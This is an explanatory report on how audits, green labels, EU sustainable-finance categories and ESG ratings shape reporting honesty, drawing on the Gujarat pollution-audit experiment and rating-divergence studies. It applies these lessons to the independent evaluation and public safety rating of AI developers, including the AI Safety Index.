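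To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of its plants near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. If the plants had produced this cluster by aiming for the limit, the back-checks would have shown it too.

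Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings under the old system met the legal limit, compared with about 85% of the readings auditors reported. The new system cut the gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, and auditors' particle readings still clustered under the limit more than they should have.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more violations at the plants where they had the new incentives. This suggests that the new system did not simply attract better auditors. Nor had better pay made these firms more honest in general, because they could have spent the extra money on accurate work in both groups.

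The plants also polluted less. The researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits, and the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

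The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often remained above the limit. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

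The experiment cannot separate the effects of the new system's four parts, because every plant in the treatment group received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not assign that timing at random. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. A plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the bill, and an auditor who faced no back-checks could keep the higher fee and invent the readings.

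Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does. The test also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with auditors if the system had continued.

### How investors respond to labels

Audits are meant to make information accurate, but buyers also have to use it. Several recent experiments tested whether retail investors (people who invest their own savings) do.

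In *Financing Climate Protection*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues (2026) asked 1,219 German investors to choose between two funds for a €1,000 investment. The funds were financially identical, but one came with a donation to a carbon offset organisation. The researchers varied the fees to find how much extra each person would pay for the fund with the donation. They carried out the choices of five randomly selected participants with real money, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

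People were willing to pay for a climate benefit, but a tenfold increase in the emissions saved raised the amount they would pay by only about 20% on average.

Some participants read about the benefit in plain text, and others saw a label with up to five green leaves. A strict version of the label gave the more effective fund three leaves and the less effective fund one. A loose version gave them five and three. Participants could look up what the leaves meant in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Compared with plain text, the strict label made people respond more to the size of the benefit, and the loose label made them respond less.

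More leaves also made people feel better about the investment and pay more for it, regardless of the actual benefit. A fund company that can choose between labels therefore has a reason to prefer the one with looser criteria. Mandatory criteria would remove that choice, but officials would still have to set them strictly enough to be useful.

An official label may also fail because people don't understand it. Since March 2021, the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation has required funds to place themselves in one of three categories. "Article 9" funds have a sustainable objective, "Article 8" funds promote environmental or social characteristics, and "Article 6" covers the rest.

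In *The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing*, Allcott, Egan and colleagues (2026) asked European investors to build a portfolio from a set of funds and varied the information they saw. Showing the funds' article numbers alone hardly changed their choices. Adding plain definitions of the categories had a much larger effect, which suggests many investors cared about sustainability but could not interpret the official terms.

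The European Commission has proposed replacing the present system with clearer product categories. Güse, Hessenius and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 experiment in which such categories influenced retail investors at least as much as the extent of a fund's disclosures did. When investors saw both, the category mattered more. Relying on the category is convenient for investors if it is accurate, but a misleading category could outweigh accurate details printed beside it.

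Few people seem to look for the details. Janssen and Zhang (2025), in *Do Retail Investors Care About ESG Ratings?*, surveyed 2,025 German retail investors. About two in three said they owned sustainable share funds, but only 6% actively used ESG ratings in their own decisions. Regulators who hope the public will use disclosures to police green claims are relying on a small minority.

### Applying the results to AI developers

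Duflo and colleagues believe the conflict of interest they studied exists in every market for third-party audits. An AI developer that picks its own outside evaluators is in a similar position to a Gujarat plant. Its evaluators do not necessarily file false reports. The Gujarat auditors competed on price for routine work, and an evaluator with a valuable reputation has more to lose. But Duflo and colleagues note that reputation has not reliably kept American auditors honest, even in markets that a few large firms dominate.

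A regulator could copy much of the Gujarat system by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a common fund. It might assign them for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for audits where learning about the client is expensive. It could not easily measure the effect with a randomized trial, as was done in Gujarat, because there are far fewer leading AI developers than textile factories there. If it randomly divided half a dozen companies into groups, one unusual company could account for any difference between the groups.

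Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. The engineering colleges could catch a false reading because they measured the same pollutant at the same place with the same method. A second team could rerun a benchmark on the same version of an AI model and compare the scores. But a second evaluation cannot settle whether the first evaluator was right to conclude that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other could also encourage them to avoid unusual tests, which is another example of the multitask problem.

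The Gujarat plants also had a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Accurate reports changed the behaviour of the plants most at risk of its penalties and hardly affected the others. Better audits of AI developers may likewise achieve little unless a bad result has consequences, such as a delay to a model's release.

Lyon and Maxwell's model suggests that punishing misleading safety claims without requiring testing could lead developers that have tested little to stop making claims. Outsiders would then not know whether a silent developer was hiding bad results or had no results. A duty to test would make silence more suspicious. But the model assumes that everyone can tell a success from a failure when they see one, whereas AI researchers often disagree about whether a test result is reassuring.

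The label experiments are the weakest guide to AI safety claims. Their participants were choosing where to put savings, while AI developers also sell to companies and governments that can employ experts to read a technical report. These buyers may pay more attention to detail than the German investors did, but they may still care mainly about their own risks, even though a dangerous model could harm people who never bought it. If they valued other people's safety the way those investors valued the climate, a developer that made its model ten times safer for the public could charge only slightly more for it.

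## What happened when companies and funds had to report by official categories

The European Union applied its green categories to large listed companies and investment funds all at once, rather than trying them out on a random sample of companies, as the Gujarat researchers did with their audit system. Researchers therefore have to compare years, companies or types of fund. They can see fairly easily what companies reported and where investors put their money. It is harder to establish that the rules caused a change, because energy prices, climate policy and public opinion were changing at the same time.

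### What companies reported

The accounting firm EY (2025), which sells audits and advice on taxonomy reports, surveyed the reports of 332 listed companies in 20 countries for the 2024 financial year, excluding banks and insurers. An academic dataset gives similar averages for the year before. Schmoll and Jatowt (2025, *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports*) collected the figures of 190 companies, most of them German or Austrian, to test whether AI models could do this kind of reporting.

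| Share of company total | EY, average, 2024 | Schmoll and Jatowt, average, 2023 | Schmoll and Jatowt, median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible turnover | 36% | 33% | 17% |
| Aligned turnover | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Eligible capital expenditure | 46% | 39% | 30% |
| Aligned capital expenditure | 16% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Eligible operating expenditure | 36% | 30% | 10% |
| Aligned operating expenditure | 12% | 9% | 0% |

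The median, the figure for the company in the middle of the ranking, describes a typical company better than the average does. In both samples, at least half the companies reported no aligned turnover. EY counted 169 such companies out of 332, so the other 163 must have an average aligned share of about 20% to produce the overall average of 10%.

The figures depend heavily on the industry. Electricity and other utility companies reported 45% of their turnover as eligible and 32% as aligned. Vehicle makers and transport companies had the highest eligible share, at 70%, but only 11% was aligned. Makers of consumer products reported 2% as eligible, because the official list covers little of what they do. The average eligible share was 12% for Polish companies and 58% for French ones, a difference EY attributes mainly to the industries in each country's sample.

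A company can also score zero because of paperwork. EY counted 69 companies that did not report compliance with the human rights safeguards, and 51 of them gave no explanation. No activity counts as aligned without these safeguards, so failure to report compliance could account for up to 69 of the 169 zeros. EY also found that some companies reported cautiously because they could not gather the documents or were unsure what the rules required. These companies may have understated how green they were.

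The average aligned share of turnover was the same in 2024 as in 2023, and the share of companies with no aligned capital expenditure rose from 36% to 43%. EY's sample changed between the two years, so individual companies did not necessarily cut their aligned investment. But if the taxonomy had quickly redirected company investment, the effect should have appeared first in the capital expenditure figures, and it did not.

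### How consistently companies applied the rules

In the first year, companies mostly tried to comply but lacked the systems to do it well. *Consequences of sustainability reporting mandates* (2024) covers the reports of 45 Austrian companies for the 2021 financial year, for which companies had to publish only their eligible shares. The researchers started with 75 companies and excluded 21 financial firms and nine whose industries were not on the official list. Almost all of the 45 published the required percentages, but far fewer published the required explanations of how they calculated them.

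Three years later, many companies still left out explanations. In EY's survey, 69% of companies described how they had checked their activities against the technical screening criteria, and 61% covered both the contribution tests and the harm tests. Only 62% broke their figures down by environmental objective as the rules required, up from 47% a year earlier. About 12% had to revise figures from the previous year.

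EY also found that companies in different industries and countries still applied the taxonomy inconsistently, despite several rounds of official guidance. The problem was worst for activities outside the EU, where local law often differs from the European standards that the criteria refer to. An investor who compares an aligned share of 12% with one of 18% is therefore partly comparing how two companies interpreted the rules. Auditors had checked the taxonomy figures of 86% of the companies, but only six companies had obtained reasonable assurance, the stricter standard.

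### What changed inside companies

A reporting rule can change a company's behaviour in two ways. Investors, customers or campaigners may read the report and put pressure on the company. Or managers may learn something while preparing the report and act on it before anyone outside sees it.

The Austrian study offers some evidence for the second. In May and June 2022 the researchers interviewed 20 people from companies, financial firms, auditors and campaign groups. Interviewees said the taxonomy had prompted internal discussions about company strategy, and they described a stronger sense of competition over sustainability. By then companies had published only one round of figures.

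However, discussions do not show that new investment followed. The interviewees described effects that nobody had measured, and a third of the companies and financial firms the researchers approached declined to take part. Those that agreed may have taken the subject more seriously than the rest.

### How investors used the figures

Professional investors do not seem to treat a large eligible share as proof that a company is green. *Does the EU Taxonomy Regulation Nudge Investors?* compares the taxonomy figures of companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index with how much of each company investment funds owned in 2021 and 2022. Funds committed to sustainability owned more of the companies with high aligned shares and less of those that had both high eligible revenue and a poor carbon record. Conventional funds owned less of companies with high eligible revenue.

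These are correlations, and a sustainable fund may have owned a wind farm operator long before the taxonomy existed. The finding about aligned shares also rests on very little data, because companies did not have to publish those shares for 2021. Still, sustainable funds evidently distinguished companies that were only on the list from those that also passed the tests. The figures seem to have been most useful to specialists, who already had other ways of finding green companies.

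In *ESG Disclosure and Green Investment in the EU*, a Dutch central bank working paper that gives the author's own views, Levels (2026) reviewed 99 publications from 2010 to 2025. Companies with better ESG disclosure or performance generally found it easier to raise money and paid less for it, although the results were mixed. The evidence was stronger for loans and bonds than for shares.

The review measures the allocation and cost of capital, so it cannot show whether companies' claims became more honest. A company could get a cheaper loan because a bank believed an exaggerated report. Of the 99 publications, 56 used ESG ratings as a stand-in for disclosure or performance, and rating agencies base their scores partly on what companies publish about themselves. Levels also cites several studies in which share prices did not react to news of greenwashing or similar controversies. If that is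 typical, investors cannot be relied on to punish a company when its claims turn out to be false.

Only a minority of the publications in the review evaluate EU laws directly. One study found that companies reporting aligned activities had higher market values and profits than those reporting none, but successful companies may find it easier to afford clean equipment and good records. Another found that share prices fell on average when news made an earlier EU reporting law more likely, apparently because investors expected the law to cost companies more than it brought them.

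### How disclosure classes became labels

Funds offer better evidence than companies because researchers can look up what a fund owns. Legislators wrote Articles 8 and 9 of the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation as disclosure rules, under which a manager chose a fund's class and then had to explain the claims that went with it. Many managers advertised the article number as a mark of quality, although Article 8 set no minimum standard for what a fund could hold.

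In late 2022 and early 2023, managers moved many funds from Article 9 down to Article 8. The European Commission had said that an Article 9 fund should hold only sustainable investments, apart from items such as cash, and more detailed disclosure rules were about to take effect. Moving a fund down made its description more accurate without changing its investments.

The classes seem to have attracted money. Becker, Martin and Walter (2022), one of the studies that Levels reviewed, compared European funds with funds outside the EU. After the regulation took effect, Article 8 and 9 funds received more new money than the comparison group, and the ESG scores of European funds improved. This is surprising because article numbers alone hardly affected investors' choices in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Financial advisers and institutions, who know what the article numbers mean, may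 have directed much of the money, or managers may have put their most popular funds in the higher classes.

Studies of the funds' holdings disagree, partly because they measure greenness differently. Sanctuary and colleagues (2025) found that Article 8 and 9 funds were largely the same as conventional ones, except among energy funds. Mazzolini and colleagues (2025) found that Article 9 funds put more money into low-carbon industries but had carbon footprints similar to those of conventional funds. Popescu and colleagues (2023) found that Article 9 funds had a much smaller carbon footprint for their size, but that the average carbon intensity of the companies they held was no lower.

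The last result is possible because the two measures divide emissions by different things. A fund's relative carbon footprint is emissions per million euros invested, while a company's carbon intensity is its emissions per million euros of revenue. Suppose two companies each emit 100,000 tonnes a year on revenue of €1 billion, and investors value one at €1 billion and the other at €4 billion. Both have a carbon intensity of 100 tonnes per million euros. But a million euros invested in the first company accounts for 100 tonnes of emissions, and the same sum invested in the second accounts for 25. A fund that swapped the first company for the second would cut that investment's footprint by three quarters, even though the second business is no cleaner.

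### Measuring greenwashing before and after the rules

To measure greenwashing by funds, researchers need to compare how green a fund claims to be with how green its investments are. If the gap shrinks after a rule takes effect, and shrinks more than it does among funds that make no green claims, the rule may have made funds more honest.

Of the studies in Levels's review, *Does the EU Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation Mitigate Greenwashing?* (Abouarab, Mishra and Wolfe, 2025) comes closest to addressing this question. It reports less greenwashing among Article 9 funds than among Article 6 funds after the regulation took effect. The Article 9 funds had also reduced the carbon in their portfolios by holding more of the cleaner companies and less of the dirtier ones. The study found no such improvement in greenwashing among Article 8 funds. This fits the wording of the law, because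 Article 9's "sustainable objective" is a stronger commitment than Article 8's "promotes environmental characteristics" and leaves a manager less room for interpretation.

A class label can also become more accurate without any fund changing what it owns. Suppose ten funds call themselves Article 9, and sustainable investments make up 95% of four of them and 50% of the other six. The average is 68%. If the managers of the six weaker funds reclassify them as Article 8, the Article 9 average rises to 95%. A regulator or journalist who compares only the published averages for each class could easily mistake the departures for an improvement in the funds' holdings. Researchers can avoid this error by keeping each fund in its original class throughout the study.

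The departures do nothing for the climate, but they still help investors, because the remaining Article 9 funds are closer to what the label suggests. Similarly, if an official list led an AI developer to stop describing its work on chatbot politeness as safety research, the public would have a more accurate picture of the company, but there would be no more research into dangerous failures.

### Fund names and the new categories

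ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, went beyond requiring disclosure in its guidelines on fund names. According to the investment magazine IPE, a fund with a sustainability-related term in its name must put a set share of its money into qualifying assets. ESMA set that share at 80%, and existing funds have had to comply since May 2025. Funds with words such as "sustainable" in their names must also exclude many fossil fuel companies.

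A manager whose fund falls short of the guidelines can either sell the offending investments or change the fund's name. For example, a fund called "Sustainable Europe" might have 10% of its money in oil companies that the guidelines no longer allow under that name. If those shares have done well, the manager may prefer to rename the fund "Europe Select". Both responses comply and stop the name from misleading people, but only selling changes the portfolio. The number of renamed funds therefore measures how many names were hard to justify. To learn whether the guidelines changed investment, researchers have to compare the holdings, before and after, of the funds that kept their names.

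EU legislators now want to turn the disclosure classes into proper categories with minimum standards. The European Commission proposed the change on 20 November 2025 (Proskauer, 2026), and the European Parliament and national governments reached a political agreement on 19 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products*, 2026). Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, said the changes would make products "more trustworthy and easier to design and sell" (Sustainability Online, *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products*, 2026).

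The EU's simplified sustainability rules for financial products will create three categories, according to a Turkish news report, Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek*. "Sustainable" products contribute to a sustainability goal, and "transition" products invest in companies or projects on a credible path towards one. "ESG basics" products take ESG criteria into account but meet neither of the stricter standards. At least 70% of a product's investments must fit the strategy of its category, and each category excludes certain harmful industries. Only products in one of the three categories may make ESG claims in their names or marketing. Funds sold solely to professional investors can choose whether to follow the classification rules.

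Parliament and the governments still have to approve the text formally, and the rules will apply two years after publication, so the present system will stay in place until at least the end of 2028. The new threshold is also lower than ESMA's threshold for fund names. A fund with 75% of its money in qualifying assets would qualify for a category but could not use a green name unless ESMA changes its guidelines. When IPE asked about the overlap after the Commission published its proposal, ESMA said only that it was studying the text.

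The conditions for fossil fuel companies show how much a rule's effect depends on where officials set the threshold. A transition fund may invest in a fossil fuel company that has a dated plan to cut emissions in line with the Paris climate agreement, devotes 20% of its capital expenditure to taxonomy-aligned activities, and raises that share over time. Yet the 16 oil and gas companies in EY's survey already reported an average of 20% for 2024, so many of them could probably meet the spending requirement without changing anything, at least at first.

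The investor association Eurosif (2026) criticised a similar condition in September, before the negotiators' final talks. It objected that a company could make isolated green investments and go on expanding its fossil fuel business. An oil company with €10 billion of capital expenditure could meet a 20% requirement with €2 billion of wind farms and spend much of the rest on new oil fields. A parliamentary committee had proposed requiring such companies to spend more on aligned activities than on fossil fuel expansion, which would have kept this company's spending on new oil fields below €2 billion. Eurosif also complained that neither the committee nor the governments had included a "do no significant harm" test in the "sustainable" category.

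### Whether conduct changed

The official categories clearly changed what companies and funds publish, and led many managers to describe their funds more modestly. They probably also changed some portfolios, mainly among Article 9 funds, though the size of the change depends on how it is measured. There is much less evidence that companies themselves became cleaner. Most of it comes from the Austrian interviews, and aligned spending stayed flat, which suggests they did not.

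Even a large change in fund holdings might do little to reduce pollution. When a fund sells its shares in a steelmaker, another investor buys them and the steelworks keeps running as before. The sale matters if so many investors sell that the steelmaker has to pay more to raise money. This is why Levels looked at the cost of capital, and why it is a serious problem that there is little direct evidence on EU laws. The figures for aligned shares also go back only a few years, which is less time than it takes to rebuild a steelworks.

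Part of the gap comes from the way the EU introduced its rules. Companies began calculating aligned shares because the law required it, so most have no earlier figure to compare with the first one. Levels recommends that researchers record what companies were already disclosing before a rule took effect. A regulator defining AI safety activities could make this much easier by collecting spending and staffing figures from developers a year or two before publishing the definitions. Developers would then have less opportunity to relabel existing work, and researchers could tell whether a later rise in reported safety work came from new projects or from relabelling.

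## Why raters disagree about the same company

More than half of the publications in Levels's review used ESG ratings to judge companies, so their findings depend partly on which rating the researchers chose. An agency produces an ESG rating by collecting information from a company and other sources, scoring the company on topics such as water use and labour practices, and usually combining the scores into one number. There were more than 140 raters by 2022, according to *Peer Groups Matter* (2026).

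Investors use ESG ratings much as they use credit ratings, but credit raters have an easier job. They all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and they work from accounts that follow long-established standards. ESG raters must first decide what good performance means, and companies have a lot of freedom over what they report.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, reported an average correlation of 0.54 between different agencies' ESG ratings, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.

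### How far the ratings diverge

Berg and colleagues compared six widely used agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Their main sample was the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014. The correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A company in Sustainalytics's top tenth could score below average with another agency. The average correlation also depends on which agencies are included. MIT Sloan reported that it was 0.61 in an earlier version of the study, which left out MSCI.

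The agencies disagreed even about simple facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the correlation between the agencies' ratings on this was only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's tended to reach opposite conclusions.

Raters agreed more on the environment as a whole (0.53) than on water (0.36) or energy (0.38), perhaps because some differences cancel out when an agency adds up its scores. An investor who cares about one topic can therefore expect less agreement than the overall ratings suggest.

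Disagreement among raters also weakens a company's reason to improve. If one agency rewards a costly change and another ignores it, managers can't tell whether investors will notice. A company that ties its chief executive's pay to one rating may improve only its score on that rating.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and colleagues treat a rating as a weighted sum of category scores:

*R* = *w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*C*ₙ

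Each *C* is the company's score in one category, such as emissions, and each *w* is the weight the agency gives that category. Two agencies can disagree because they include different categories (scope), score the same category differently (measurement), or give the categories different weights.

Suppose one agency rates a company on emissions and labour practices, with equal weights. It gives the company 80 for emissions and 40 for labour, where the score is low because many workers leave each year. The table shows what a second agency would publish if it differed from the first in only one of three respects, and then in all three.

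| Second agency's approach | Emissions | Labour | Lobbying | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first agency | 80 × 50% | 40 × 50% | not rated | 60 |
| Different scope: adds lobbying | 80 × 37.5% | 40 × 37.5% | 0 × 25% | 45 |
| Different measurement: judges labour by court cases, not staff turnover | 80 × 50% | 80 × 50% | not rated | 80 |
| Different weight: counts emissions twice as much as labour | 80 × 66.7% | 40 × 33.3% | not rated | 67 |
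| All three differences | 80 × 50% | 80 × 25% | 0 × 25% | 60 |

In the last row, the agencies publish the same rating even though they disagree about what to include, how to score it and how much weight to give it. Matching ratings are therefore weak evidence that two agencies view a company the same way.

To separate the three sources of disagreement in real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. The resulting simple formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings, so they approximate the agencies' methods fairly well.

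For each pair of agencies, the researchers attributed differences to scope when they came from categories that only one agency covered. They then applied the same weights to both agencies' scores in the shared categories and attributed any difference that remained there to measurement. They attributed the rest of the total difference to weight.

On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The split varied between pairs of raters. Scope accounted for 81% of the divergence between KLD and MSCI, which had the same owner and probably used similar data. Measurement accounted for 79% of the divergence between Moody's and Refinitiv.

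The small role of weight is the most secure of these results, because under every method, persuading agencies to agree on weights would have done little to reduce their disagreement. Measurement remained the largest source of disagreement in data from 2017 and with a different set of categories, but scope was just as important under an alternative statistical method.

### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that an agency that was generous to a company in one category, such as water, was more likely to be generous to it in another, such as human rights. They called this the rater effect. It would not appear if measurement differences were random. The company and the category together explained 47% of the variation in category scores, and adding each agency's general view of each company raised this to 62%.

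One possible reason is that agencies assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so an analyst who admires a company may give it the benefit of the doubt on every topic. Another is that some agencies will not give a company a good score on a question it left blank in their questionnaire, whatever its actual performance. A company that ignores the questionnaire would then get low scores in many unrelated categories.

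Averaging several ratings reduces random errors, but the rater effect limits what investors can gain from it because an analyst's general opinion of a company is not random.

### Why more disclosure can increase disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that ESG raters disagree more about companies that disclose more. Regulators often expect disclosure to bring raters closer together, as it tends to do for credit ratings. The 2019 draft, whose final version was published in 2022, covers 5,637 companies in 69 countries between 2004 and 2016. When ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics were put on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of a company's ratings was typically 12.3 points.

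When a company's disclosure score rose by 15 points out of 100, the spread of its ratings grew by about 1.4 points, or 11% of the typical spread. The effect is modest, but disclosure also made extreme disagreements more likely.

Companies choose how much to disclose, so something else about them might explain the pattern. To address this, Christensen and colleagues looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. Raters' disagreement about the affected companies grew relative to their disagreement about the others. The researchers advise caution about this test because many of the observations came from a few countries and some mandates had little effect on disclosure.

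Their explanation starts with how agencies score a company that publishes nothing. Analysts told them that they follow simple rules. If an important fact is missing, they assume the company performs badly, but if hardly anyone in the industry reports that fact, they assume the company is average. Different agencies use similar rules, so they reach similar scores.

Once the company publishes its injury rate, each agency has to decide whether the rate is good. If the company also publishes deaths and lost working days, the agencies may judge it by different figures. For example, the software company Workday expanded its sustainability report from 54 to 98 pages for 2015. Thomson Reuters then raised Workday's environmental score, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

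So before disclosure, the agencies were partly agreeing on a guess. A wider spread of ratings after disclosure may be an improvement if some agencies are now closer to the truth, but the study can't show whether they are.

Christensen and colleagues found that environmental and social disclosures accounted for the result, and governance disclosures did not. They suggest this is because people have had longer to agree on what good governance is. However, Berg and colleagues found that agencies' governance ratings had a lower average correlation (0.30) than their environmental or social ratings, which is hard to reconcile with a settled standard. The two studies used different agencies and different measures of disagreement, which may explain part of the conflict.

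Disagreement also depends on the kind of information being rated. According to the American Accounting Association's *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About*, a summary of the 2022 version, outcomes leave more room for subjective interpretation than inputs do. Raters can easily agree that a company has a safety policy, but agreeing on whether its injury rate is acceptable is harder. Scoring companies on their policies would therefore produce more consistent ratings, but it would measure something that matters less. ESG measurement has mostly covered activities rather than outcomes, according to *ESG*, an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

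### Whether disagreement is a fault

Some disagreement between raters is useful. One investor may care mainly about the climate and another about workers, and a single official rating could not serve both. Berg and colleagues therefore accept differences in scope and weight, but they object to differences in measurement because they think ratings should rest on facts that anyone can check.

But their measurement category includes more than factual errors, so the 56% is not an error rate. In the example above, staff turnover and court cases both reflect how a company treats its workers, and an agency might have good reasons to prefer either. The researchers could not compare identical indicators, because most agencies do not share their raw data. If they had counted only identical indicators as common ground, they would have found none, and all the divergence would have counted as scope. The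 disagreement over who chairs the board is different, since at least one agency must have used wrong or outdated information, or recorded something other than the plain fact.

Noisy ratings can still contain information. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) treats each rating as an imperfect measurement of the same underlying quality. Random errors in the ratings make the link between ESG performance and share returns look weaker than it is. Correcting for these errors with other agencies' ratings typically made the estimated link about twice as strong. The correction works best if agencies make their mistakes independently, which they would not do if they copied each other's assumptions.

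Agencies also revise their own scores. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) cites evidence that changes in one provider's methods altered scores it had already published, which changed the results of research that used them. A company can therefore appear to have improved in 2015 because an agency changed its methods years later.

Governments could end the divergence by imposing a standard method, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this. They argue that it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and remove the incentive to find a better one. *Aggregate Confusion* recommends a milder approach in which governments standardise what companies disclose and require agencies to sort their data into common categories, but leave each agency free to choose its method.

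Standardising disclosure differs from increasing it. If every company had to publish an injury rate calculated in the same way, agencies would have fewer figures to choose from, but they could still disagree about what rate is acceptable.

### The EU's rules for ESG raters

The EU regulates ESG rating agencies but does not prescribe their methods, so two agencies that follow all the rules can still give the same company opposite ratings. Regulation (EU) 2024/3005, which began to apply in July 2026, puts the agencies under ESMA's supervision. They must explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest, such as those from selling advice to the companies they rate.

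Transparency should help investors most in understanding differences in scope and weight, because an agency can describe both in a published method. These differences accounted for 44% of the divergence in the 2014 data. Measurement is harder to make transparent, because an investor who knows that two agencies both rate "labour practices" still needs to see their indicators, and ideally the data, to understand why the scores differ.

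The rules on conflicts of interest may do less to reduce divergence. Investors paid for the ESG ratings that Berg and colleagues studied, so companies could not shop around for a lenient agency, as they sometimes can with credit ratings. The researchers left open whether agencies have other reasons to favour certain companies. The regulation has applied for only five months, and a fair test of its effect would need at least a year of ratings from before and after.

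### Public ratings of AI developers

AI developers now receive similar ratings, though campaigners and researchers publish these for free. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition, from July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from what the companies had published, and sent them a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. An A is worth 4 points and an F counts as failing. The number of indicators in each domain is in brackets.

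| Company | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
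| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

The scope is broad. "Current harms" alone covers benchmark scores, watermarks, privacy, safety incidents and military work. "Existential safety" is about preparing for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. A reader who cares about only one of these topics can learn more from the grade for its domain than from the overall score.

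The published grades allow a rough test of how much the choice of domains matters. Leaving out any one of the six domains would not change the order of the top four companies, but it could change the order lower down. Without "current harms", Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI would all score roughly 0.7, and xAI could rank anywhere from fifth to seventh. The 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything.

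Scope also complicates comparisons over time. xAI fell from fourth place in the previous edition to seventh. Its conduct may have worsened, but the institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the domain where xAI now gets an F, and one expert to the panel. For the first time, xAI also failed to return the survey, which counts directly against a company because taking part is one of the 37 indicators.

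The weights are partly hidden. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so the ten indicators on information sharing count for as much as the four on safety frameworks. Within a domain, each expert decides which indicators matter most. This lets the experts use their judgement, but outsiders can't work out how much a particular practice contributed to a grade.

Measurement is the most serious problem, as it was for ESG ratings. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also struggles to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and four of those five took the top four places. Those four may be safer, or they may have scored higher because they gave the experts more information.

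The experts may disagree most about these well-documented companies, if Christensen and colleagues' finding carries over to AI. A rater effect is also possible, because the same expert can grade a company in several domains. Outsiders can't check either possibility while the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. A C+ could mean that every expert thought the company mediocre, or that some graded it high and others low.

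Other ratings cover narrower ground. SaferAI, a research nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University researchers launched in 2023, rates how much developers disclose about their models. The ratings have different subjects:

| Rating | What it judges | What a high rating would leave open |
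|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices, model behaviour, governance and disclosure | Which of these the company does well |
| SaferAI's ratings | Published safety frameworks | Whether the company follows its framework |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure about models | Whether the models are safe |

A developer could rank first in one of these ratings and near the bottom of another without either rater making a mistake. A company that published a frank account of a dangerous model would deserve a good mark for transparency and a poor one for safety. If it advertised only the transparency mark, it would be misleading people, even though the claim was true.

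Agreement between these ratings would not be independent confirmation either. The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence in that domain, though its own experts did the grading. If SaferAI had overlooked a flaw in a company's framework, those experts could easily have missed it too.

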